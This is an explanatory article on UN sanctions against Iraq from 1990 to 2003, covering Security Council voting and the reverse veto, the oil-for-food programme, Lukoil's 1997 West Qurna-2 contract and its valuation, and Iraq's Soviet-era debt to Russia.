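# Russia's oil contracts and unpaid loans in Iraq, and its votes on UN sanctions

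## Sanctions on Iraq and the votes needed to end them

The UN Security Council imposed near-total trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept them in place until 2003. Only the Council could end them. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five can block a resolution by voting against it. Russia had a financial interest in the result and spent much of the 1990s trying to ease the sanctions, but it could not use its veto to lift them.

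Russia had two financial claims in Iraq, and neither could pay out until UN sanctions ended. Lukoil, a Russian oil company, led the group that signed a contract in 1997 to develop West Qurna-2, an oil field in southern Iraq. Iraq also owed the Russian state billions of dollars in Soviet-era debt. The sanctions began in 1990, the Security Council set its terms for ending them in 1991, and Iraq began selling oil under UN supervision in December 1996. The sanctions ended in 2003, after a US-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein's government.

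### What the Council banned, and its terms for lifting the bans

UN Security Council resolution 661 of 6 August 1990 imposed the sanctions on Iraq. Every state had to stop its people and companies from buying Iraqi exports, including oil, and from selling Iraq anything except medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. States also had to keep funds from reaching the Iraqi government or any business in Iraq. They had to apply these bans regardless of existing contracts or licences. Thirteen Council members voted for the resolution, which set no end date, while Cuba and Yemen abstained.

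The declared aim of the sanctions in 1990 was to get Iraq out of Kuwait. A military coalition did that in February 1991. The UN Security Council could then have lifted the sanctions, but it kept them and added new conditions in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and all work on nuclear weapons. It also had to admit inspectors from a new UN Special Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and accept monitoring afterwards.

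The two parts of the embargo had different conditions for ending. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, which kept Iraqi oil off the legal market, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion and there was "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" on disarmament. For the ban on selling to Iraq, the Council promised only a review every two months, based on the Iraqi government's "policies and practices". This standard was so loose that a government that disliked Saddam Hussein could find Iraq short of it almost regardless of what the inspectors reported. If the Council reached no decision at a review, both bans stayed in place.

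Under the sanctions, an oil company could sign a contract with Baghdad but could not invest in the field or export the oil. In resolution 687, the Security Council declared void every statement Iraq had made since August 1990 repudiating its foreign debt, and demanded that Iraq repay what it owed. But the Council also left in place the export ban that deprived Iraq of the income to repay its creditors.

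### Nine votes and no veto

"Council agreement" meant a vote under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' page *Voting System* reproduces. A draft resolution on any matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and a "no" from any of the five permanent members defeats it, even if the other fourteen members support it.

An abstention does not count towards the nine votes needed, and it does not block a resolution, although the Charter calls for "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which reads as though all five must vote yes. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace how practice settled the point. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate noted that his voting against a draft about Spain would make its adoption impossible, then abstained, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases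 followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in an advisory opinion on Namibia.

An abstention by a permanent member therefore counts no more than one by an elected member. Russia could block a draft by abstaining only if at least six other members also declined to vote for it.

### The reverse veto

To lift the sanctions, Russia needed nine votes in favour and no veto from the United States or Britain. If Russia had tabled a draft in 1998 stating that Iraq had disarmed and that the oil ban was over, either country could have defeated it, even if the other fourteen members had voted in favour. Either could therefore keep the sanctions in place without a draft or a majority.

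The legal scholar David Caron named this power the reverse veto in a 1993 article. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2015) uses the term for any situation in which one permanent member can block the ending of a resolution. She gives Iraq as an example, writing that the United States' reverse veto prevented any easing of the sanctions after the Gulf War.

A single permanent member could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place with its veto because they had no end date. When the Council imposes sanctions for a fixed period, as Galbraith notes it did for a year with Liberia in 2001, the governments that want to keep them must find nine votes for renewal, and any permanent member can end them by vetoing it. Moscow's best chance to insist on a time limit for Iraq came in 1990 and 1991, when the Soviet Union still held the seat and could have vetoed both founding resolutions, but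 it voted for them.

The vague conditions for ending sanctions helped members that wanted to keep them. *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995), from MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, traced the reverse veto to the ambiguity of the resolutions, which let each permanent member decide for itself whether Iraq had met their objectives. The ambiguity mattered, but the voting rule mattered more. Even under a perfectly precise test, the United States could still have voted no, though it would have had a harder time explaining why. *Iraq* (Blanchard and Katzman, 2007), a report for the US Congress, records some critics' charge that Washington meant to maintain the sanctions indefinitely, whether or not Iraq complied, to weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on power. If the critics were right, no inspection report could have won Russia the American abstention it needed.

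### What Russia could do instead

The mildest move left to Russia was to abstain, which registered displeasure but usually changed nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003) lists 39 resolutions that the Council adopted on Iraq from 1992 to 2002, all but seven unanimously. Russia abstained on two in the autumn of 1997 and on two more in December 1999. In October 1997 five members, including Russia, abstained on a text condemning Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and ten voted for it. If two of those ten had abstained, the text would have failed without a veto.

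Russia's ordinary veto was more useful in negotiations before a vote than in the vote itself. The United States and Britain could keep the existing sanctions without Russian help, but to add new measures, such as a travel ban on Iraqi officials or a new inspection body, they needed a text that Russia would not veto. Russia could therefore weaken a draft in negotiation, or block the new measure if its sponsors would not compromise. It is hard to count how often this worked, because a list of adopted resolutions omits the drafts that sponsors dropped and the provisions they cut from the others.

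The oil-for-food programme, the one large exception to the embargo, gave Russia two other options. It could press its case in the committee that supervised Iraq's trade, or refuse to renew the programme.

### The oil-for-food programme

Without oil revenue, Iraq could not import enough food and medicine, and living conditions worsened sharply between 1991 and 1995. In 1991 the Council had offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months, but Iraq rejected the offer as too small and as an infringement of its sovereignty, according to Blanchard and Katzman. UN Security Council resolution 986 (1995), passed unanimously on 14 April 1995, allowed states to import up to $1 billion of Iraqi oil every 90 days. Iraq initially resisted this offer too, but it reached an agreement with the UN in May 1996, and the first oil was shipped in December.

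Buyers paid the full price of the oil into an escrow account rather than to Baghdad. The UN controlled the account and could release money only for purposes that the Council had listed. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of a panel that investigated corruption in the programme, puts the original shares for civilian goods at 53 percent for central and southern Iraq and 13 percent for the Kurdish north. Another 30 percent compensated victims of the invasion. The remaining 4 percent covered the UN's own costs, the weapons inspectors and repayments to states that had advanced money earlier.

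The Council repeated in resolution 986 that Iraq had a duty to service its foreign debt, but it did not include Iraq's old creditors on the list of those who could be paid from the account. The UN therefore had no authority to use the account to pay Russia.

The UN reviewed spending contract by contract. Iraq chose a supplier and signed a contract, which then went to the Sanctions Committee, also known as the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it. Every Council member had a seat, and the committee decided by consensus, so any member could stop a contract by placing a hold on it. Blanchard and Katzman report that the United States often placed holds on goods with both civilian and military uses. Holds mattered especially between 1998 and 2002, when no weapons inspectors were working in Iraq and the UN staff who monitored deliveries had no training in weapons inspection.

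A majority could not override a hold. This gave the United States a second blocking power, over single shipments of pumps or spare parts, and Russia could do little but argue for their release. At the Council's meeting of 19 November 1999, according to a United Nations press release (1999), one speaker blamed late deliveries on the committee members who blocked applications. The consensus rule also let Russia refuse any tightening of the committee's procedures. The Council removed most civilian goods from the committee's control only in 2002. This change grew out of smart sanctions, the US and British plan of 2001 to free civilian trade while tightening controls on military goods and smuggling.

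In February 1998 the Council raised the programme's ceiling on oil sales to $5.256 billion for each six-month phase. It removed the ceiling in December 1999, in resolution 1284.

### A renewal that fails

Unlike the embargo, the permission to import Iraqi oil had a time limit. Under resolution 986 it ran for an initial 180 days, after which the Council had to renew it with the usual nine votes and no veto. About twice a year, then, the United States and Britain needed Russia not to vote no, which gave Russia a chance to ask for something in return. The two countries wanted the programme to continue because it relieved some of the suffering that was turning opinion against the sanctions, and they would have been blamed again if it had collapsed.

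In late 1999 the Council was keeping the oil-for-food programme going with short extensions, the latest of which ran out on 4 December. On 3 December it voted on resolution 1280 (1999), which extended the programme for one more week. If Russia had vetoed the resolution and the Council had not agreed on a substitute, the programme's authorization would have expired the next day.

| Rule | End date | After a failed renewal |
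|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying Iraqi oil and other goods | None | Applies in full again |
| Ban on selling to Iraq and sending it funds | None | Stays, with the old exemptions for food, medicine and approved civilian supplies |
| Disarmament conditions and the duty to repay foreign debt | None | Stay |
| Permission to import Iraqi oil | Set at each renewal | Lapses |
| Escrow account and its spending rules | None in the 1995 text | Stay under the 1995 text; doubtful by 1999 |

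The last row is uncertain because the Council changed how it drafted the time limits. In 1995 it put a limit only on the two paragraphs that allowed oil imports, so the UN could have kept spending money already in the account after sales stopped. Later renewals were broader. For example, resolution 1281 (1999) extended all the provisions of resolution 986, with some exceptions, which implies that more than the import permission would otherwise have expired.

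On either reading, a refusal would have ended Iraq's only lawful income from oil and restored the 1990 embargo in full. Lukoil would still have been unable to work its field, and Russia would have been no closer to collecting its debt. The refusal would have embarrassed the United States and Britain, but it would first have hurt Iraq, whose government Russia hoped would repay it.

Russia abstained with China and Malaysia, and the text passed with eleven votes, according to the United Nations press release *Security Council extends oil-for-food programme for Iraq by one week* (1999). France refused to take part in the vote. In the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, the French delegate objects that the resolution could not be carried out in practice and that it arose from a different negotiation, over resolution 1284. If he was right, the text's backers were using the deadline too,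 extending the programme only briefly to press the other members to settle. One abstention cannot establish Russia's motives, but it is consistent with disliking the text and not wanting the oil sales to end.

A week later the Council voted unanimously to renew the programme for the usual 180 days. By 20 December Iraqi exports had resumed on schedule, according to *Security Council Passes Iraq Omnibus Resolution* (1999) in the oil-industry weekly MEES. The Council approved very short renewals twice more before the war, for thirty days in 2001 and nine days in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service list.

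## The West Qurna-2 contract of 1997

The oil-for-food renewals let Iraq sell oil but did not let foreign companies invest in its fields. Lukoil had signed a contract for one of the best, West Qurna-2, in 1997, soon after the programme began. It is the northern part of West Qurna, Iraq's largest field, near the southern port of Basra. By early 2026, West Qurna-2 supplied about 9 percent of the country's crude, according to The National's *Iraq and Chevron sign initial deal to develop Lukoil-run West Qurna 2* (2026).

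### The partners and their plan

Iraq's oil minister, Amir Rashid, and Russia's fuel and energy minister, Pyotr Rodionov, signed the agreement in Baghdad on 21 March 1997. Iraq's parliament approved it unanimously in April. The Revolutionary Command Council, Saddam Hussein's highest governing body, ratified it on 6 May, according to MEES's *Iraq Ratifies Oil Agreement With Russia And Holds Gas Talks With Turkey* (1997).

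The Russian state owned both of Lukoil's Russian partners, Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport, and part of Lukoil itself. An Iraqi state company held the remaining quarter of the project. The original shares below come from Knott's *Iraq building E&D project list for post-U.N. sanctions period* (1997), and the later ones from LUKOIL's *Vagit Alekperov Discusses West Qurnah Project with Abdel Aziz al-Hakim* (2003).

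| Partner | Share in 1997 | Share in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lukoil | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Zarubezhneft | 11.25% | 3.25% |
| Machinoimport | 11.25% | 3.25% |
| Iraqi state partner | 25% | 25% |

The two Russian state companies gave up most of their stake to Lukoil, reducing their combined share from 22.5 percent to 6.5 percent. Iraq's 25 percent share followed its model contract of the early 1990s, which reserved that amount for a state body, as Husari explains in *The Model Producing Oil Field Technical Service Contract (PFTSC)*.

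The contract was for 23 years, with an option to extend it by five. Rashid said the field would produce 600,000 barrels a day. Estimates of its reserves ranged from 6 billion to 8 billion barrels, so the partners did not expect the oil to run out before the contract ended.

Reports of the deal's size range from $3.5 billion (Knott) to about $4 billion (LUKOIL). These figures are the companies' planned cost of developing the field, and the contract's value to them depended on how much they could earn beyond that.

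### How a production sharing agreement pays

In a production sharing agreement, the state keeps legal ownership of the oil in the ground, and the company puts up the money to extract it. *Crude Designs* (Muttitt 2005), a campaign report against such contracts in Iraq, describes how each side is paid. The company first takes part of the output, known as cost oil, and sells it to recover its spending, usually up to a yearly limit. The company and the state then divide what is left, the profit oil, in agreed proportions. The state may also charge a royalty on all output, tax the company's profit and collect a bonus at signing.

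Muttitt gives an example with invented terms. From every $100 of oil, the state takes a royalty of $15 and the company takes $40 to cover its costs. The state gets 60 percent of the remaining $45, and the company gets 40 percent, or $18. The company then pays 40 percent tax on its share, which comes to $7.20. It keeps $50.80, of which $40 repays its costs and $10.80 is profit. That profit is 18 percent of the $60 that the field earned above its costs.

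Iraq and Lukoil did not publish the contract's terms. According to Knott, MEES understood at the time of signing that the companies would pay all the development costs, recover them from an agreed share of production and split the rest with the government, but it did not have the percentages. MEES published more detail in 2004, in *Lukoil Seeks West Qurna Development/ Iraq Debt Deal*, and Muttitt applied those terms in an economic model of three Iraqi fields. In the model, the company earned between 20 and 57 percent a year on its investment with oil at $40 a barrel.

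Those are high returns for an industry that commonly aims for 12 percent, but $40 a barrel was about double the price of the late 1990s. Jordan agreed to pay Iraq $19.10 a barrel for its 1997 supplies. Muttitt does not give the profit split behind the result, so readers cannot recalculate the returns at 1997 prices from that report alone.

### What Lukoil had to do under sanctions

Accounts differ on what the partners had to do before sanctions ended. According to the Washington Institute's *Oil, Business, and the Future of Iraqi Sanctions* (1997), a compilation of publicly reported deals, the Russian side had to spend $200 million while sanctions were still in force and lend Iraq $100 million to buy equipment. According to Al Bawaba's *Lukoil* (2002), the companies would start developing the field once the UN lifted sanctions, and until then would do only preparatory work allowed under the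 sanctions, such as geological surveys and cost estimates.

Russian officials contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, from the first week. At the signing ceremony Rodionov announced that work would begin whether or not the Security Council lifted the sanctions. Four days later Viktor Posuvalyuk, a deputy foreign minister, said much the same. He then reportedly changed position, saying that projects would start when sanctions ended. Until then the partners would only arrange financing, list suppliers and prepare deliveries, without moving any equipment or money.

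The $200 million figure has good support. In February 2003, after Iraq had cancelled the contract, its acting oil minister, Samir al-Najm, complained that Lukoil should have spent about $200 million over three years and had not invested a dollar (Energy Intelligence, *It's Final*, 2003). Al-Najm had a motive to exaggerate Lukoil's failure, but the figure was already in print by November 1997, five years before the two sides fell out over it.

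The limit on what Lukoil could lawfully do is even better supported, because it follows from the sanctions themselves. A loan to Baghdad would have broken the ban on sending funds to Iraq, and so would paying an Iraqi state firm to build roads and pipelines at the field. Surveys and cost estimates were legally safer, but they are unlikely to have used up $200 million. Most probably, the contract contained both a spending commitment and a promise to respect the sanctions, and Lukoil could not fully meet the commitment without breaking the promise.

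Support for the $100 million loan is weaker. Muttitt mentions no loan, only an unusually large signature bonus of $100 million, payable at the start. Because the sums match, the two reports may describe the same payment. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Lukoil Seeking Return to Iraq with Russian Government Support*, written in 2007, gives a larger commitment of $495 million in the first three years. That may refer to the first three years of full development, which never began.

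Russian companies could drill in Iraq under sanctions as paid contractors, selling Iraq a service through a channel that the UN controlled. In March 2000 Tatneft, another Russian oil company, signed a contract with an Iraqi state company to drill 33 wells. According to a report in the International Chamber of Commerce's digital library, the Sanctions Committee approved the contract, but Tatneft had to wait for the UN to open a credit at a Western bank before the contract took effect.

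Lukoil's contract could not easily operate under the oil-for-food programme, which required buyers to pay the full price of Iraqi oil into the UN's escrow account. Lukoil would have put its own money into Iraq and taken oil as repayment.

### Who would have received the oil

At 600,000 barrels a day, the field would have produced 219 million barrels a year and about 5.04 billion over 23 years. That total is slightly too high because it assumes full output from the first day, which the partners did not expect to reach until the seventh year. LUKOIL estimated that the field would produce 4.8 billion barrels over the life of the contract.

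The CIA's *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* (2002) says the consortium was entitled to at least 4 billion barrels. Taken literally, that would be about 80 percent of the field's output, which is hard to reconcile with what Iraq expected to earn. Rashid said in 1997 that Iraq would receive about $70 billion over the 23 years. If the consortium had taken 4 billion barrels, Iraq would have been left with 1 billion, plus another 1 billion through its quarter of the consortium. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to sell those 2 billion barrels at about $34 each, far above any price it was getting at the time.

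Dividing $70 billion by the field's entire output gives just under $14 a barrel, which is plausible. The CIA's figure is therefore probably the value of the project's total output, or of the Russian partners' 75 percent stake in that output, before Iraq took its share.

If the Jordanian price of $19.10 a barrel had held for the whole term, the field would have earned about $96 billion. If Iraq took $70 billion of that, the foreign partners would have had $26 billion left. Subtracting $4 billion for development and an assumed $1 a barrel for running costs gives a profit of about $17 billion. This rough estimate is more likely too high than too low, since two thirds of the output would have been fairly heavy crude, which usually sells for less.

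Lukoil put a higher value on its rights. In April 2003 its vice-president, Leonid Fedun, threatened to sue for at least $20 billion any company that took over the field (Watkins 2003, *Disputes flare anew over Iraqi E&D contracts*). Fedun was trying to scare off rivals, so $20 billion is best read as an upper limit on the value of those rights.

### How delay reduced the contract's value

Money due in ten years is worth less than the same amount today, because today's money can earn a return in the meantime. Companies therefore discount future payments, reducing each by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. The oil industry commonly uses a rate of 12 percent above inflation, according to Muttitt. At that rate, $100 due in a year is worth $89 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth $32.

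The table below applies this to Fedun's $20 billion. It rests on four assumptions:

- Lukoil's profit would total $20 billion, before discounting.
- The profit would arrive in equal yearly amounts of about $870 million for 23 years, starting one year after sanctions end.
- The discount rate is 12 percent.
- In the columns with cancellation risk, there is a 10 percent chance in each year of waiting that Lukoil loses the contract without compensation.

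Nobody knows the true risk of cancellation, so 10 percent is a round-number assumption for a contract with a government that was under sanctions and threat of attack.

| Years until sanctions end | Value today, no cancellation risk | Value today, 10% yearly risk | Same risk, and contract ends in 2020 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
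| 6 | $3.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 10 | $2.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.6 billion |

Even with no wait, discounting cuts the $20 billion to $6.7 billion, because most of the profit lies many years away. A six-year wait halves what remains, and the assumed risk of cancellation nearly halves it again. If Lukoil's real profit would have been $5 billion rather than Fedun's $20 billion, every amount in the table would be a quarter as large, but a six-year wait with the same risk would still remove about 73 percent of the discounted value.

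The last column accounts for a possible flaw in the contract. Eurasia Daily Monitor describes it as valid until 2020, 23 years after the signing. If that is right, the term was running while the field stood idle, and Lukoil lost a year of production for each year of sanctions. This reduces the present value only slightly, because the lost years come at the end of the contract, when discounted production is worth little.

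The real figures would probably have been lower. Lukoil would have had to build wells and pipelines for several years before making a profit, and a Russian company in the 1990s may well have needed a return above 12 percent to justify the risk. However, a Lukoil spokesman said the contract allowed the company to take disputes to arbitration in Geneva, so it might have received some compensation if the contract was cancelled.

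By the same arithmetic, Lukoil had a reason to spend as little as possible while it waited. If it had spent $200 million in 1997 and sanctions had ended six years later, it would have needed $395 million back just to earn 12 percent a year, or about $740 million allowing for the assumed risk of losing the contract. Holding the contract without spending cost almost nothing and kept the chance of a very large profit. Lukoil denied that it had broken the agreement, and Knott reports that it was believed to have at least surveyed the field's surface equipment. But for Baghdad, a partner that waited without spending was of little use unless its government was helping to end the sanctions.

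### Why Iraq signed before anyone could drill

Iraq had commercial reasons to find foreign partners early. Before the Gulf War it could produce 3.5 million barrels a day, and it wanted to reach 6 million by 2010. Its oil ministry put the cost of restoring and expanding production at $25 billion in the first five to eight years after sanctions, money Iraq did not have. Companies that already held contracts could plan and start work sooner. Russian firms were also a natural choice for West Qurna because they had begun developing the field before the war.

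Those reasons do not explain why Iraq committed one of its largest fields to Lukoil in 1997, while sanctions were still in place. If Iraq had waited until sanctions ended, more companies could have bid, and it could have asked for better terms. According to the Washington Institute, nine American oil companies, including Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, had already told Iraq they were interested.

Iraq hoped for political help in return. Manouchehr Takin, an analyst at the Centre for Global Energy Studies in London, told Knott that the Iraqis were using all the influence they could in international politics, and that the companies with contracts lined up all had government backing. Muttitt similarly describes a regime that badly needed cash up front and wanted Russian support in the Security Council.

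The clearest evidence comes from Faiz Shaheen, Iraq's deputy oil minister. Some time after the Council removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales in December 1999, he warned Lukoil that it could lose the field if it did not start work. In Neftegaz.ru's *Iraq Warns Russia Over Oil Fields*, he says that Iraq had awarded the contract "to the Russian people and the Russian government" and that they owed performance in return. An ordinary seller would have named the company that signed, so Shaheen plainly regarded the Russian state as the other party to the bargain. He was, however, asking for work on the field rather than a vote.

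The contract suited this purpose because Iraq gave up very little at the time. Iraq promised a share of oil that it could not yet develop and would have to deliver only if the sanctions ended. If Russia proved unhelpful, Iraq could threaten to give the field to someone else, as it did repeatedly before cancelling the contract in December 2002.

Iraq made similar offers to other permanent members of the Security Council. Chinese state companies signed for the smaller Al-Ahdab field in 1997, and Iraq promised two giant fields to France's Elf and Total, which would not sign until sanctions were lifted. But the wish to win Security Council votes cannot explain every deal. Iraq was negotiating with about 40 companies from 25 countries, and it signed a gas agreement with Turkish firms and approved an Indian group's plan for the Al Halfaya field, though neither Turkey nor India had a veto.

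### Russia's other energy deals in Iraq

West Qurna-2 was by far the most advanced of Russia's large projects. The Washington Institute's list from November 1997 contains nine Russian entries, most of them still talks or expressions of interest.

| Companies | Project | Stage in November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Lukoil, Zarubezhneft, Machinoimport | West Qurna-2 | Production sharing agreement signed |
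| Machinoimport | Check on the state of the capital at West Qurna | Protocol signed |
| Zarubezhneft, Rosneft | Joint drilling venture | Signed |
| Zarubezhneft, Machinoimport | A further oil layer at North Rumaila, to raise the field to about 500,000 barrels a day | Seeking final terms |
| Lukoil | "Sixth Station" at West Qurna | Talks begun |
| Machinoimport | Luhais and Suba fields | Talks begun |
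| Kondpetroleum, Sidanko | Rafidain field | Talks begun |
| A Russian consortium | Mansuriyah gas field and its neighbours | Talks on joining a Turkish-led project |
| Lukoil, Machinoimport, Zarubezhneft, Tatneft | Water injection at North Rumaila | Interest expressed |

Only the first entry gave Russian companies a signed right to a share of Iraqi oil. The same companies appear repeatedly in the list, so a few firms, two of them state-owned, held most of Russia's oil prospects in the country.

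The list had grown by December 2002, when the CIA estimated that Russian firms had about $10 billion of other signed or potential contracts in Iraq. It noted that the two governments might sign a long-term agreement early in 2003 covering more than 60 further projects. The $10 billion total includes contracts that had not been signed, and it does not measure profit. The agency still ranked West Qurna-2 as Iraq's largest contract with a Russian company.

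In January 2003, weeks after cancelling Lukoil's contract, Iraq signed three more oil accords with Russia, according to Fox News' *Iraq, Russia Sign Three Oil Accords*. Rigzone's *Lukoil Regains Iraqi Contract* names some of the winners of that round. Stroytransgaz, a construction company linked to the gas producer Gazprom, received an exploration block in the western desert, and Soyuzneftegaz received the Rafidain field. Zarubezhneft won preliminary approval for Nahr Umr, one of the two giant fields Iraq had earlier promised to the French.

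## Iraq's Soviet-era debt to Russia

Iraq's debt to Russia was mostly for weapons that the Soviet Union had sold it on credit during the Iran-Iraq war, from 1980 to 1988. Iraq stopped paying when the sanctions began in August 1990. Over the next 18 years, estimates of the debt ranged from $3.5 billion to $12.9 billion.

### How the debt arose

In 1979 Iraq had almost no foreign debt and held about $35 billion in reserves (Hinrichsen 2019, *Tracing Iraqi Sovereign Debt Through Defaults and Restructuring*). It used up the reserves early in the war with Iran and then borrowed. By the end of 1988 it owed about $86 billion abroad, nearly three times its yearly output. *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to a US-led investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes, puts the country's arms purchases from 1980 to 1989 at $54.7 billion.

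The Soviet Union was Iraq's most important arms supplier. Between 1980 and 1987 it provided more than $8 billion worth of weapons, according to Country Studies, a reference series. Other credits paid for Soviet-built civilian projects. RIA Novosti's *Russia will gain nothing from writing off Iraq's debt* (2004) puts the total debt at $10 billion, made up of $8.5 billion in state debt and $1.5 billion in commercial loans.

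Iraq paid the Soviet Union partly in oil. In 1989 it shipped 11.9 million tons of crude, much of which the Soviet Union resold to other countries, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Moscow Fears Iraq Won't Pay Back Big Debt* (1990). This oil was worth about $1.6 billion at the official exchange rate. For 1990 Iraq agreed to pay another $1.6 billion in oil and $350 million in hard currency, together equal to about 10.5 million tons of oil. When the sanctions stopped the trade that August, Iraq had delivered 6.5 million tons of oil and paid $46 million. Some of this oil may have paid for current imports rather than old loans, but Iraq was clearly able to make substantial payments before the sanctions.

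Russia took over the claim after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Sergey Storchak, a Russian deputy finance minister, describes the bargain in *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club*. In 1992 and 1993 Russia agreed with most of the other former Soviet republics to take on their shares of the Soviet Union's foreign debt, about $97 billion in all. In return it received the Soviet Union's claims on other countries, with a face value of about $150 billion. Few of those countries paid. About $10 billion fell due in 1992, and Russia collected $120 million.

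### Why the estimates differ

The figures below come from different dates, and only some include interest or discounts. The Paris Club is an informal group of creditor governments that agrees on common terms for reducing or rescheduling a country's debts.

| Date | Amount | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1990 | $6.4 billion | Soviet magazine | 3.79 billion roubles at the official rate |
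| End of 1990 | About $5 billion | Later estimate | Debt after the 1990 oil deliveries |
| Early 1990s | About $10 billion | Russian minister | Not explained |
| February 1996 | $7 billion | Russian official | Sum that Iraq promised to repay |
| 2001 to 2003 | About $8 billion | Press reports | Includes interest |
| July 2003 | $3.45 billion | Paris Club | After a discount on Soviet-era claims |
| July 2003 | Nearly $9 billion | Russian Finance Ministry | Includes unpaid interest |
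| November 2004 | $10.5 billion | Russian finance minister | Before any write-off |
| February 2008 | $12.9 billion | Russian finance minister | Total at the final settlement |

The rouble figure comes from MEES's *Developing Country Debts to Soviet Union Disclosed* (1990). Iraq delivered oil worth roughly $1 billion in 1990. If all of that went towards the debt, a little over $5 billion was left when payments stopped, which fits the year-end estimate.

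The $10 billion figure from the early 1990s is harder to explain. Pyotr Aven, Russia's minister for foreign economic relations, gave it at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and indicated that Russia was unlikely to recover much of the debt. According to Torday, in *Russia's dollars 142bn loans to Third World may be lost*, Aven did not make clear how Russia had converted its claims into dollars.

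Interest accounts for most of the later growth. The Paris Club confirmed in July 2003 that all of Iraq's debt to its members came from credits agreed before 2 August 1990. MEED's *Putin condemns US-led invasion* (2003) divides the Russian claim into $3.5 billion from the Soviet era and $4 billion from the "post-Soviet era", but the second sum is almost certainly interest, because the sanctions had made new lending illegal.

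One original sum plus interest can explain most of the Russian figures fairly well. A debt of $5 billion at the end of 1990, growing at 5.7 percent a year, would have reached $6.6 billion in early 1996, $9 billion in mid-2001, $10.8 billion in late 2004 and $12.9 billion in early 2008, which is close to most of those figures. The rate is also plausible, because Iraq's defaulted debt to the United States grew at a similar one. *Iraq's Debt Relief* (Weiss, 2011) reports that this debt rose from $2.19 billion in 1991 to about $4.1 billion by the end of Saddam Hussein's rule. That is growth of roughly 5 percent a year.

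Weiss notes that Iraq could have refused to pay interest for the years when sanctions made it illegal for banks to handle its payments. Russia could have answered that Iraq brought the sanctions on itself by invading Kuwait, and that the Security Council had ordered Iraq to keep servicing its debts. If Iraq had won this argument, Russia's claim would have fallen to about $5 billion.

### Roubles, dollars and the Paris Club discount

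Storchak writes that 95 percent of the Soviet Union's foreign claims were in Soviet currency, and that some debtors tried to repay in post-Soviet roubles, which were worth far less. Iraq's debt of 3.79 billion roubles would have come to less than $1 million at the 1996 market rate of about 5,000 roubles to the dollar. When Russia negotiated its entry to the Paris Club as a creditor, the members settled on 0.6 Soviet roubles to the dollar, close to the old official rate, which put Iraq's debt at $6.3 billion.

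Iraq had little to gain from this dispute. The 1990 list gave its debt in roubles, but Storchak says the loans were in dollars.

The terms on which Russia joined the Paris Club in September 1997 also hurt its claim on Iraq. Russia agreed to discounts of 35, 65, 70 or 80 percent on Soviet-era claims, depending on the debtor, with the highest rate for countries that had bought their arms only from the Soviet Union. Other members had been forgiving debts since 1991 while Russia had not, and the discounts were partly meant to even this out. Anatoly Chubais, a first deputy prime minister, defended the terms by arguing that such debts often traded far below face value, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997).

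Storchak does not state which discount applied to Iraq, but the final settlement suggests it was 65 percent. That discount reduces $12.9 billion to $4.5 billion, and the 80 percent cut that the Paris Club agreed for Iraq in 2004 reduces this to $0.9 billion. The result matches the $900 million that Iraq still owed under the February 2008 settlement, according to Dawn's *Russia writes off $12bn Iraq debt* (2008).

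The same discount probably explains the Paris Club's low figure of $3.45 billion, which is 35 percent of $9.9 billion. IRNA's *Iraqi debts should be rescheduled* (2003) puts the Russian Finance Ministry's total that month at close to $9 billion, including unpaid interest. The club confirmed that it had adjusted the Russian claim for Soviet-era debt.

The club also said that its country figures left out late interest. That is hard to reconcile with the $9.9 billion, which would then all be principal and far more than the Soviet Union had reported in 1990. IRNA therefore treats the $3.45 billion as the original debt and the rest as interest. The club called its numbers preliminary and had not yet checked them with Iraq, so its description may have been wrong for Russia. In either case, Iraq could not use the $3.45 billion to prove that Russia had inflated its claim, because the figure already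 included a concession.

### Why Iraq could not pay under sanctions

Resolution 687 had kept the debt legally in force by ordering Iraq to repay it. In *Resolution 692* (1991), the UN Security Council recalled that Iraq's liability for war damage was "without prejudice to its debts and obligations arising prior to 2 August 1990". Compensation for Kuwait therefore did not cancel what Iraq owed Russia. However, the Council gave only the victims of the invasion, not earlier creditors, a way to collect.

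The oil-for-food programme did not allow Iraq to repay Russia, because its escrow account had no share for old debts. Iraq also earned cash from smuggling and from sales outside the programme, but it could not lawfully send any of that money to Russia.

The largest share of the oil revenue that left Iraq went to compensation. In June 1991 the United States wanted to take half of Iraq's oil revenue for compensation, while the UN Secretary-General proposed no more than 30 percent, according to MEES's *De Cuellar Wants Iraq to Pay 30% of Oil Revenues for Compensation* (1991). Iraq objected that it could not afford even 30 percent. In a reply circulated by the United Nations (1991), Iraq said it expected about $13 billion from oil over 1991 and 1992, less than the $16 billion that the Secretary-General thought it needed for basic civilian imports. The UN Security Council set the ceiling at 30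 percent in *Resolution 705 (1991)* (1991).

Iraq would not easily have avoided the compensation charge by shipping oil straight to Russia. The UN Compensation Commission (1991), which judged claims for damage from the invasion, required anyone who bartered Iraqi oil for goods to state the oil's market price and pay the compensation fund its percentage of that price. The commission put off deciding how to treat oil exported to repay debt.

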